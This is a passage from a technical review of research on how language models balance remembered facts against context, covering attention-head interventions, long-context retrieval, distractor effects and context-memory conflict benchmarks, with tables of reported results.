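The effect did not appear on a dataset of facts from many fields, where the same intervention reduced both kinds of answer and produced more invalid ones. Yu and colleagues found that the head's weights mainly promoted geographical words, so the head may have supplied place names rather than remembered facts in general.

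Jin and colleagues removed several attention heads at once in eight open models of up to 13 billion parameters. On questions about capitals, removing context heads raised the average share of remembered answers from 49.7 to 93.7 percent. Removing memory heads raised the share based on the context from 50.3 to 88.8 percent. These results look like good evidence for two separate groups of heads, though the main experiments used only one kind of conflict, a single false sentence.

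In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested models on questions with no conflicting text, with one false sentence, or with a coherent paragraph supporting a false answer. Their benchmark, ParaConflict, covers capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, and company founders and headquarters. The following figures show how the probability of the context's answer changed when they switched off each of four influential heads in Gemma-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on questions about capitals.

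| Layer and head | One false sentence | Coherent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

The last two heads worked against the context's answer when it came in a single sentence and supported it when it came in a paragraph, so neither "memory head" nor "context head" describes them in both cases. The figures come from switching heads off, which makes the reversal causal evidence, though from one small model.

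Intervening on more heads also did not always have a larger effect. With a coherent false paragraph in the prompt, Gemma-2b gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the single most useful head raised this to 0.12, and on the top three to 0.24, but on the top ten only to 0.14. This is probably because each head works on vectors that earlier layers have already changed, so an intervention in an early layer also changes what later heads do.

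Li and colleagues designed a method to address this problem. They select a few heads that help under every type of conflict, run the model once without changes, and save those heads' outputs. During a second run, they add scaled copies of these unaltered outputs. In six open models of 1.6 to 8 billion parameters, the method steered answers towards memory or context better than earlier methods in most comparisons.

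### What shifts the balance

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, repeated the experiment with false capitals on 31 open models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Qwen3 with 32 billion. They also tested the other five kinds of fact in ParaConflict. Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, with a correlation of 0.53 between size and the rate of such answers. One reason is that small models remember fewer facts. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models recalled no book authors even without a conflict, so they had no remembered name to give instead of the one in the prompt.

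Questions about countries that appear often in text also tended to produce more remembered answers. The pattern was clear in 17 of the 31 models but disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on much more text may store even rare facts firmly. They could not examine the training text of most of the models, so they estimated frequency from public word counts. The results about size and frequency are correlational, because models and countries also differ in other ways.

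Some experiments that changed the prompt found very large effects. In Qwen3-14B, two wordings of the same question differed by 95 percentage points in how often the model gave the remembered answer. In Pythia-2.8B, adding 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question increased the share of answers taken from the context, from 29 to 93 percent. The same filler lowered that share by up to 28 points in some Qwen3 models and up to 39 points in some Ministral-3 models. Only a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer had an effect in the same direction in all 31 models.

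Training after the first stage had no consistent effect either. It lowered the rate of remembered answers by about 13 points in Qwen3 and raised it by about 21 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. A head that seems to control the choice under one wording could therefore matter much less under another. Fouilhé and colleagues also read out the probabilities of the two answers after each layer, and these separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This fits the evidence for late heads, but the researchers did not intervene on any component.

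The wording of a prompt can also affect whether a model recalls a fact it has stored. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) compared two models on questions about medical codes. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, scored 23.7 points higher than DeepSeek-V3. When both models were prompted to work through the hierarchy of codes first, the gap shrank to 7.5 points. A model that fails to recall a fact may still have it in its weights.

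### Irrelevant text before a question

Text in the context can lower the score of the right answer even when it offers no alternative. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, studied this in five open base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. They ran each question alone and then again with text in front of it that left the right answer unchanged. One set of questions tested recall of facts, and another tested whether the model could work out which person in a sentence received an object.

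The irrelevant text was either a sentence of about 12 tokens or a Wikipedia paragraph of about 100, filtered to exclude words related to the answer. For "The capital of Germany is", the sentence "Computers are useful" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. If all other logits stayed the same, this would cut the odds of "Berlin" to about a third.

To locate the cause, Kukreja and colleagues looked for heads that attended to the irrelevant text while adding less than usual to the logit of the right answer. They called the 20 highest-scoring heads in each model intrusion heads. In the four larger models, 14 to 19 of the 20 were in the last third of the layers. The vector for the "Germany" token still contained the information associated with that word. What the heads took from the irrelevant text mostly promoted words such as "computers" and did little to oppose "Berlin" directly, while their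 contributions from the rest of the prompt gave "Berlin" less support. The evidence for where the support was lost is correlational.

The intervention stopped the heads from attending to the text before the question. The table shows the average change in the correct answer's logit, first from adding irrelevant text and then from masking 14 to 17 intrusion heads that were not also top retrieval heads.

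| Model | Adding a short text | Adding a long text | Masking, short text | Masking, long text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −1.88 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −1.57 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | −0.48 | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −1.23 | +0.16 | +0.09 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −1.72 | +0.15 | +0.37 |

Qwen2.5-7B is an exception, since the short text raised the right answer's logit and masking lowered it. In Llama and Mistral, masking restored very little of the loss, so these heads' direct attention to the text can explain only a small part of it. Replacing the output of all attention heads in the middle layers with their output for the question alone restored 41 to 90 percent of the loss in the four models other than Qwen. It also removed 45 to 87 percent of the benefit of a helpful passage.

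The effect on accuracy was larger. Four of the models, all but GPT-2 XL, answered arithmetic, general and medical questions with irrelevant material added. Masking about ten intrusion heads recovered an average of 57 percent of the accuracy lost to that material. The effect may be larger because a small change in logits can change the answer when two answers are nearly tied. The average is somewhat uncertain, because the main results give a recovery of 63 percent for the medical questions, while an appendix that counts only conditions with complete results gives 45 percent.

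Replacing the last token's whole vector with the one from a clean prompt recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, and it also worked on arithmetic questions in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Because it requires a clean version of the prompt, it is useful for diagnosis but not in a working system. Masking does not need a clean prompt, but it blocks relevant text along with irrelevant text. When a prompt contained both irrelevant text and the evidence, blocking 20 intrusion heads from attending to any of it made the right answer less probable in Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

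Kukreja and colleagues also varied the length of the irrelevant text from 1 to 300 tokens. The loss in the right answer's logit levelled off at about 50 tokens, as did the intrusion heads' attention to the text. Longer texts led to more copying of irrelevant words, but a single retrieved passage of a few hundred tokens is already long enough to produce the full loss in the logit. The experiment stopped at 300 tokens, so it does not show whether the loss stays level in a prompt of 100,000 tokens.

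## Finding the relevant passage in a long context

Loading a whole collection into the context window removes the need to search for the evidence, but the model can still overlook a passage or answer from a similar one elsewhere in the prompt. This happens more often in long prompts, and researchers disagree about why. Some think that each added token makes the model slightly less reliable, whatever the token contains. Others think the errors arise because a longer prompt usually contains more text that resembles the evidence. If length itself is the cause, an operator gains by removing any text the question does not need, but if a few misleading passages cause most of the errors, removing neutral text achieves little.

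### From needle tests to "context rot"

Early tests involved almost no competition. Greg Kamradt introduced the needle-in-a-haystack test in 2023, and Tran and Saparov note in *GraphNIAH* (2026) that a single lookup answers its question.

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used more realistic material. Models received 2,655 questions from Google users, each with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were hard distractors, the most relevant passages a search could find that didn't contain the answer. When Liu and colleagues varied the position of the passage with the answer, accuracy was usually highest with that passage first or last and lowest with it in the middle, a U-shaped curve. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3 percent of the questions correctly when given only the passage with the answer, and 56.1 percent with no passages.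 With 20 or 30 passages, its accuracy at the worst position was lower than with no passages at all.

In a second task, the models received pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of one of them. Claude 1.3 did this almost perfectly, but GPT-3.5-Turbo again did worst when the relevant pair was in the middle of the context. Putting the question before the data as well as after it made performance nearly perfect on this task but barely changed the results for the Wikipedia questions.

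Later benchmarks made the task harder. RULER, from 2024, added tasks in which a model has to track a variable or combine items from across the text. NoLiMa, from 2025, removed the words that the question and the needle had in common, so models could not find the needle by matching words. In July 2025, a report by the company Chroma on 18 leading models named the general decline "context rot". According to Yinuo Liu's *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), RULER found that models could use far less text than their developers advertised, and accuracy on NoLiMa declined faster without the shared words. Liu objects that all these studies changed the length and the content of the prompt together, so they cannot show which caused the decline.

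### The position of the evidence

The U-shaped curve did not hold up well in longer prompts. *HELMET* (2024) repeated the position test with up to 128,000 tokens and six evenly spaced depths. Models generally did best when the evidence was near the end. In long inputs, many did better with evidence in the middle than at the start, whereas in the U-shaped curve performance falls from the start to the middle. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) suggests that models miss information in the middle because long training texts do too little to teach them that any position can hold crucial information. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers lay in short segments anywhere within 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, which greatly reduced the losses in the middle.

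*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied the position of a whole task instead of a single fact. The study put a school mathematics problem either in the middle or at the end of a prompt and filled the rest with other problems and their worked solutions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for prompts of about 64,000 tokens.

| Model | Problem at the end | Problem in the middle |
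|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94 | 0 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 | 8 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 | 56 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98 | 92 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 |

Each figure is based on only 50 problems, and only the four largest drops are statistically significant. Three of the four newer models (GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6) showed almost no effect. But when the filler consisted of unanswered problems, all four newer models lost 16 to 56 points in the middle, depending on the model and the length. With ordinary Wikipedia and news text as filler, most of the five older models lost almost nothing at any length. Qwen was the clear exception, losing about 30 points at 64,000 tokens.

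The wrong answers suggest that the filler problems compete with the one the model is asked to solve. Among the five older models, 76 percent of the errors matched the correct answer to a filler problem when the target problem was in the middle of the prompt, compared with 22 percent when it was at the end. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the 22 percent to coincidence, since many of the answers are small whole numbers. When they put a second copy of the problem at the end of an 8,000-token prompt, all nine models scored within four points of their usual result for a problem at the end. They concede that "positional sensitivity" may be too broad a name for this effect, because a prompt full of unanswered questions might lead a model to answer the wrong one.

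### Scores of recent models

Developers' announcements contain little information about position effects. Zhang and colleagues checked the main results tables for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. They found coding and agent benchmarks in all four tables, but no scores for the needle test, RULER or five other families of long-context benchmarks. DeepSeek reported a score on LongBench-V2, which asks questions about natural documents, only for the base version of its model, which scored 51.5 percent. The report on GLM-5.1 included needle and RULER results only for a 9-billion-parameter stand-in used to compare designs.

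*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) reports independent tests of four leading American models, three Claude models and GPT-5.5, on two benchmarks. BABILong scatters simple statements about people and objects through the text of old books, and the model must answer questions that depend on up to three of those statements. GraphWalks lists the connections in a network, and the model must find which points a given number of steps leads to. The tests used up to 32,000 tokens of text for BABILong and prompts of up to 200,000 tokens for GraphWalks. A score of 1 is perfect, and a range shows where two runs differed.

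| Model | BABILong | GraphWalks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.66–0.67 |

On BABILong, GPT-5.5 could write up to 2,048 tokens per answer, because its reasoning counts towards the limit, while the Claude models could write only 256. The gap between the two developers' scores may therefore be due as much to the set-up as to the models.

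Tran and Saparov tested newer models on a task that needs many lookups. Their benchmark lists scientific papers with their references and includes questions such as whether a chain of citations connects one paper to another. All the papers appeared in or after April 2026, so the models are unlikely to have memorized them. With contexts of up to 200,000 tokens, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 83 to 87 percent of questions correctly when the chain had up to 16 papers, and 59 percent when it had 32. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 75 percent with chains of 8 papers to 54 percent with 32. The prompt contained every fact the models needed, but a model that can find any one of them may still fail to connect them.

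### The share of attention left for the evidence

A passage can gain attention only at the expense of the others. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, use this to calculate how much a head can still give the evidence. Suppose the context contains one evidence passage and N distractors, all L tokens long. Every token in the evidence has the score z. A proportion p of the distractors are hard, with scores lower by Dₕ. The others are weak distractors, such as passages on unrelated subjects, with scores lower by the larger gap Dₑ. Leaving aside the question and the instructions, the evidence's share of the attention is

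share = L·e^z / [ L·e^z + (1 − p)·N·L·e^(z − Dₑ) + p·N·L·e^(z − Dₕ) ]

Dividing the top and bottom by L·e^z gives

share = 1 / [ 1 + (1 − p)·N·e^(−Dₑ) + p·N·e^(−Dₕ) ]

Gao and colleagues use the total number of distractor tokens where this report uses N. But the division gives the ratio of that total to the length of the evidence, which equals N when all the passages are the same length.

For the question about Peru, the evidence might be the report on Fujimori's inauguration, placed among 100 other news reports. The hard distractors are reports of earlier presidents taking office. If Dₑ is 8 and Dₕ is 1, a weak distractor adds e^(−8), or about 0.0003, to the denominator, and a hard one adds e^(−1), or about 0.37. One hard distractor therefore adds as much to the denominator as about 1,100 weak ones.

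| Hard distractors among the 100 | Share of attention on the evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

The first hard distractor lowers the share by 0.25, but the eleventh lowers it by only about 0.015, because adding another 0.37 to the denominator makes little difference once it is large. The share is therefore a convex function of p, which falls steeply at first and then levels off. For the same reason, removing only some of the distractors recovers little of the lost share. If a filter removes five of ten hard distractors, the share rises from 0.21 to just 0.35, compared with the original 0.97.

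Length also reduces the evidence's share in this formula, but much less than hard distractors do. With no hard distractors, the evidence has a share of 0.75 among 1,000 weak distractors and 0.23 among 10,000. At 100 tokens each, 10,000 passages would fill a million-token window.

The formula gives every hard distractor the same score, whereas real scores vary and a single high one can be enough to mislead the model. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, analyse this case. They assume that the scores of N distractors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and that the evidence scores at most γ. If a model needs at least half the attention to be on the evidence, then

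accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀)·Φ(γ/σ)^N

Here a₀ is the highest accuracy the model can have when the evidence gets less than half the attention, and Φ(γ/σ) is the probability that any one distractor scores below γ. If γ is three standard deviations, the chance that no distractor reaches γ is 87 percent with 100 distractors, 26 percent with 1,000 and almost zero with 10,000. To keep accuracy constant, the evidence's lead has to grow roughly as σ√(2 log N), or from about 3.0 standard deviations with 100 distractors to 5.3 with a million. That growth is slow, so a well-trained model might achieve it. N includes only the distractors that compete for attention, so it may be very small in a long prompt of unrelated text.

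### Adding hard distractors to 128,000 tokens

Gao and colleagues tested the predicted curve on questions from four datasets, one of which needs evidence from more than one passage. They filled a context of fixed length with passages of 100 to 150 tokens in random order. For the hard distractors, they used Wikipedia passages that a BM25 search returned for the question, after another model had removed any that contained the answer. The weak distractors were either a repeated sentence about grass and sky or random Wikipedia passages.

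At 128,000 tokens, accuracy usually fell fastest over the first 10 percent of hard distractors. For Qwen2.5-7B, on questions from Google users with the repeated sentence as filler, that first tenth accounted for 58 percent of the total drop in accuracy, compared with the 10 percent expected if every hard distractor did equal damage. The pattern also appeared in a model with 80 billion parameters, but in some settings the first tenth did not reduce accuracy.

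In the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the measured gap was about 7 to 10 for weak distractors and about 2 to 3 for hard ones. The difference averaged 5.83, so a hard token added about 340 times as much to the denominator as a weak one. The difference shrank from 8.0 when 1 percent of the distractors were hard to 4.1 when 90 percent were. The formula treats both gaps as constants, so it describes the start of the curve better than the whole curve.

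Dividing all the scores by 0.9 before the softmax should favour the evidence slightly, because its score is the highest, but in Llama-3.1-8B it lowered accuracy at every proportion of hard distractors. Gao and colleagues think the change disrupts a network that learned to work with undivided scores. Their explanation may be right, but the attention account still lacks a successful causal test.

### Whether filtering helps

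Filtering a prompt removes distracting passages but also shortens it, so Gao and colleagues tested the two effects separately. One series began with about 131,000 tokens, 80 percent of them hard distractors, and removed only hard distractors. Another began with 20 percent hard distractors and removed only random passages. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series as the prompts shrank to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard distractors had an advantage only at the last step, to 27,000 tokens, when hard distractors made up 3 percent of the text in the first series and 97 percent in the second. A third experiment shortened the prompts while keeping the proportion of hard distractors at 20, 50 or 80 percent. Accuracy again rose, and the proportion made little difference.

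The attention formula does not predict this result. In the second series, random passages were removed while all of the roughly 26,000 tokens of hard distractors stayed in the prompt. The random passages should have contributed almost nothing to the denominator, yet removing them helped about as much as removing hard distractors did in the first series. Either length itself hurts performance, or random Wikipedia passages draw more attention than the repeated sentence does. The published gaps for weak distractors come from the repeated sentence, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

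Gao and colleagues advise developers to keep hard distractors out of the prompt, which means preferring a search that returns few wrong passages, even if it misses some right ones. This is difficult because searches tend to rank hard distractors highly.

### Whether length alone does harm

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove competition altogether. They placed filler between each problem's evidence and its question, and checked separately whether the model could still recite both word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 percent.

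The essays might still have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with spaces. Accuracy on every task fell by at least 7 percent in Llama and in Mistral-7B, a model of similar size. Placing the evidence directly before the question, after all the spaces, did not prevent the losses. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it at all, while leaving the evidence and the question as far apart as before. These are the results for Llama:

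| Task | Correct with no filler, % | Correct with 30,000 masked tokens, % |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 |
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 62.8 | 41.7 |
| Writing code | 57.3 | 7.3 |

Mistral lost between 7.9 and 34 points. Larger commercial models were steadier when the filler was spaces. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 scored higher on school mathematics with the spaces than without them. The published results for Claude are unreliable, since the figures for two tasks are identical in every column.

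Du and colleagues asked models to recite the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contained only the recited text. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score in school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on two RULER tasks. Such gains would be expected if length lowers accuracy, but they do not show that length was the cause, because the new prompt also leaves out anything distracting in the essays.

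Yinuo Liu's experiments suggest that masking is a poor way to measure the effect of length. Each prompt contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and a question asking for that code. The rest of the prompt is either neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), the same neutral text masked, or more statements about secret codes. The prompt's length and the position of the evidence stay the same. The table shows the share of correct answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

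| Text around the evidence | Length in tokens | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 8,000 to 32,000 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Neutral, masked | 32,000 | 0.48 to 0.54 |
| Competing statements | 8,000 to 32,000 | 0.11 to 0.21 |

Adding visible neutral text barely reduced this model's correct answers, but masking the same text reduced them by nearly half. Liu explains that masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which a model never encounters in training. This gap may therefore explain part of the losses that Du and colleagues measured with masked filler. Three of the other four models were similarly steady with neutral text up to 4,000 tokens. The fourth, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 0.91 at about 2,000 tokens.

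The figures for competing statements need more caution than Liu's title suggests. Each competing statement gives a code for a noun chosen at random from a list of 51, so some give a different code for the river. A 32,000-token prompt contains about 50 of these on average. Nothing in the task as described marks 4821 as the right code, so a wrong answer in such a prompt may reflect a contradiction in the text more than a failure to find the evidence. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 when no competing statement gave a code for the river, and 0.25 to 0.52 when at least one did. Statements about the codes of other things made very little difference.

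Liu also recorded the share of attention on the evidence in 126,473 trials. The logarithm of this share explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the length explained 2 to 8 percent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the right answer's probability hardly fell until the share dropped to about 0.35, and then it fell quickly. These are correlations, because Liu did not intervene on attention. The retrieval experiments use a single synthetic task and models of at most 3 billion parameters, and the comparison of attention with length covers only two of the models beyond 8,000 tokens.

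Length may harm simple retrieval less than it harms reasoning. Liu repeated the masking experiment on general-knowledge questions and found that 30,000 masked tokens lowered scores by 11 to 18 points in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. A smaller test compared several kinds of filler at 4,096 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 percent with no filler, 57.5 percent with visible neutral text, 53.9 percent with masked filler and 36.0 percent with spaces. Thousands of spaces in a row are probably as unusual an input for a model as a gap in its position numbers, so the whitespace results of Du and colleagues may also overstate the harm from ordinary text. Liu did not test visible neutral text on these questions beyond about 4,000 tokens, and it remains an open question whether length alone harms reasoning at the lengths for which Du and colleagues claimed it does.

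Longer prompts seem to reduce accuracy more on questions that depend on several facts. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) lengthened prompts from 256 to 2,048 tokens by adding passages from unrelated questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 30.5 percent on questions that combine facts from several documents, but only from 63.5 to 57.0 percent on questions that one passage can answer. This experiment also changed length and content together, so it doesn't show why the first kind of question is more vulnerable.

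### Which kinds of resemblance do damage

The effect of hard distractors depends on how they resemble the relevant passage. Ghaffari and colleagues gave models 300 records, about 20,000 tokens, and varied only the content of the 299 that did not hold the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 was always right when those records were unrelated to the question or covered the same field but a different attribute. Its accuracy fell to 88.9 percent when they followed the same template as the right record but described other people or things. Oddly, records about people who shared a surname with the subject of the question did not lower its accuracy. GPT-4.1 showed smaller differences, and Claude's drop was the only statistically significant one.

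*GraphNIAH* found no reliable effect from filler in the same format as the evidence. Tran and Saparov filled the rest of the prompt with computer code, essays, books, Wikipedia passages or more networks of cited papers, which look just like the evidence. No two types of filler differed significantly in their effect on any of the three models. This agrees with Liu's result for statements about other subjects. A model can tell papers apart by their titles, as it can tell a river's code from a mountain's. The passages that Gao and colleagues retrieved by word matching are about the same subject as the question, which may be why they did more damage even though they didn't contradict the evidence.

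### Length effects in recent models

Arjmandi shortened prompts in two ways. The first method cut text from the middle without regard to its content. When only a quarter of the prompt remained, all four models did much worse on both BABILong and GraphWalks. On BABILong, this was because the necessary facts remained in fewer than 1 percent of cases. The second method removed only text that the answer did not depend on. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 then gained 0.08 and 0.10 on BABILong, while Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 stayed within 0.02 of their original scores. No model's score changed significantly on GraphWalks.

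For the two stronger models, a prompt four times as long as necessary did not measurably hurt performance on these tasks. Arjmandi also tested the Claude models on MRCR v2, in which a long conversation contains several identical requests and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. Removing unneeded turns lowered Sonnet's score by 0.11, a significant drop, so even careful shortening has risks.

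Tran and Saparov tested much longer prompts, giving GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash citation questions in contexts of 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. Luna scored between 38 and 44 percent at all three lengths, while Gemini's score fell from 71 to 64 to 60 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, but with at most 100 questions per length, the test could easily have missed a real loss of ten points. Luna's score also had less room to fall than its average suggests, because about a third of the questions asked how many papers a chain of citations could reach, and Luna got none of these right in the other experiments.

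The failures on this benchmark often looked like searches that ended too early. When Luna had to choose which of four papers a chain of citations could reach, it was right 68 percent of the time. Tran and Saparov then added a fifth option, which was never correct, saying that none of the four could be reached. Luna chose it for 85 of 100 questions, wrote about half as much reasoning as before, and was right 14 percent of the time.

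## When a retrieved passage contradicts the model's memory

A model can find the relevant passage in its context and still answer from memory. It can also abandon a correct answer because a passage contains a wrong one. Attention heads carry both answers towards the output, as described earlier, but an operator sees only the final answer. Most experiments on context-memory conflict therefore examine only the model's replies. Researchers ask a question without any document to learn what the model remembers, ask it again with a passage that gives a different answer, and compare the two replies.

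### Measuring the choice

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models on questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places. They report 1,294 questions, though the six sets they list add up to 1,278. Each question came with a passage that contained the right answer, and they made false versions of the passage with errors of different sizes. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. For names they used three grades of error, so Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

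With r(x) for the model's answer to question x from memory and r(x | c) for its answer after reading passage c, the three measures are:

accuracy = P( r(x | c) is right, given that c or r(x) is right )

prior bias = P( r(x | c) is wrong, given that c is right and r(x) is wrong )

context bias = P( r(x | c) is wrong, given that c is wrong and r(x) is right )

"Prior" here means the answer from memory. Either bias figure alone can mislead, because a model would have no context bias if it always ignored passages and no prior bias if it always copied them. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed each source. The first three columns cover only cases where memory was right and the passage wrong, and the last two cover only the reverse.

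| Model | Kept its right answer | Took the wrong passage | Gave another answer | Took the right passage | Kept its wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 90.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 16.3 | 88.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8 | 49.0 | 12.2 | 86.0 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 | 90.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 84.1 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 79.3 | 4.1 |

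GPT-4o replaced its own correct answer with the passage's wrong one in 60.8 percent of such cases, and Claude Opus did so in 31.3 percent. The two models accepted corrections at almost the same rate when their own answers were wrong, so Claude Opus was better at telling correct passages from incorrect ones and not merely more likely to keep its own answer.

Elsewhere Wu and colleagues put context bias at 30.4 percent for GPT-4o and 15.7 percent for Claude Opus. For all six models these figures are half of those in the table, as they would be if the denominator included both groups of cases, weighted equally. The formal definition counts every wrong answer, including those that match neither source, so it gives a third set of figures, with 67.3 percent for GPT-4o and 41.5 percent for Claude Opus.

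### How blatant the error is, and how sure the model is

The models adopted false values less often the further those values were from the truth. For example, they were more likely to accept a dose 20 percent too high than one ten times too high. Claude Opus followed the passage 30 percent less than GPT-4o did for errors of the same size. Because the researchers set the size of the error themselves, the drop in adoption as errors grew is good evidence that implausibility causes models to reject a value. Models might therefore resist a true but surprising update as much as they resist a large error.

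For the three models with available token probabilities, Wu and colleagues also compared the probability a model assigned to its own answer with how often it adopted the passage's answer instead. In all six subjects, adoption fell as confidence rose. A 10-point rise in confidence went with a fall of 1 to 4.5 points in adoption. This is a correlation, and the questions a model answers confidently may differ from the rest in other ways.

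One simple way to use this pattern is to answer each question with and without the passage and keep the answer with the higher probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 69.3 percent. Because the model's probabilities tend to be much higher when it has a passage to copy from, the researchers also tried ranking the probabilities separately for answers with and without the passage, then comparing the ranks. Accuracy reached 75.4 percent, but prior bias rose from 2.1 to 8.5 percent on the measure that divides by both groups. Accuracy here gives false and true passages equal weight. In a collection with few errors, the method could do more harm by ignoring true passages than good by ignoring false ones.

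### Why earlier studies disagreed

Two earlier studies seem to contradict each other. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained T5, a text-generating model, to answer questions from passages. They then replaced the answer wherever it occurred in a passage. For example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war in 1917. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. A model trained on questions from Google users still gave the original answer up to 20 percent of the time, and one trained on news questions did so up to 75 percent of the time. Larger versions of T5 gave the original answer more often.

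Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, got opposite results from two ways of making false passages. They asked eight models to answer questions and give background for each answer, and kept only the answers that a model repeated when shown its own background text. When the researchers made a false passage by swapping names, the models kept to their original answers. One such passage called London the capital of the USA and went on to mention the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered Washington. When ChatGPT wrote a new passage supporting the false answer, the models readily adopted that answer. Both results come from the same study, so a difference between models cannot explain the contrast.

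Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, proposes that studies like these have compared different situations:

- If the model sees one document and has not yet committed to an answer, the quality of the document mostly decides.
- If the model's own answer is also present, the choice depends mostly on how well the model knows the fact.
- If the prompt names the source to use, the instruction decides.

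He tested five models on 450 questions, most of them about films, books and other creative works. He used Wikipedia page views to estimate how well a model would know each subject. The false document was a single sentence, and the table shows the percentage of answers that followed it.

| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer, least-viewed third | After the model's own answer, most-viewed third | Told to use its own knowledge |
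|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

The last column comes from 100 of the questions. On the same 100, all five models followed the document every time when instructed to use only the document. For four of them, the instruction changed the answers more than anything else in the study. DeepSeek's own earlier answer had a larger effect, lowering adoption by about 43 points, compared with 29 for the instruction. Part of the 43-point drop was hedging, since a quarter of DeepSeek's replies in that condition matched neither source.

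The account explains some of the disagreement. On this account, the two older studies differ because a passage with one name swapped still fits the original answer, while a freshly written, coherent passage doesn't. The contrast within Xie and colleagues' study supports this. So do the results of Fouilhé and colleagues, who found that coherent paragraphs raised the probability of the false answer in the open models they tested by a median of 0.19 compared with a single false sentence, with gains ranging from 0.01 to 0.57.

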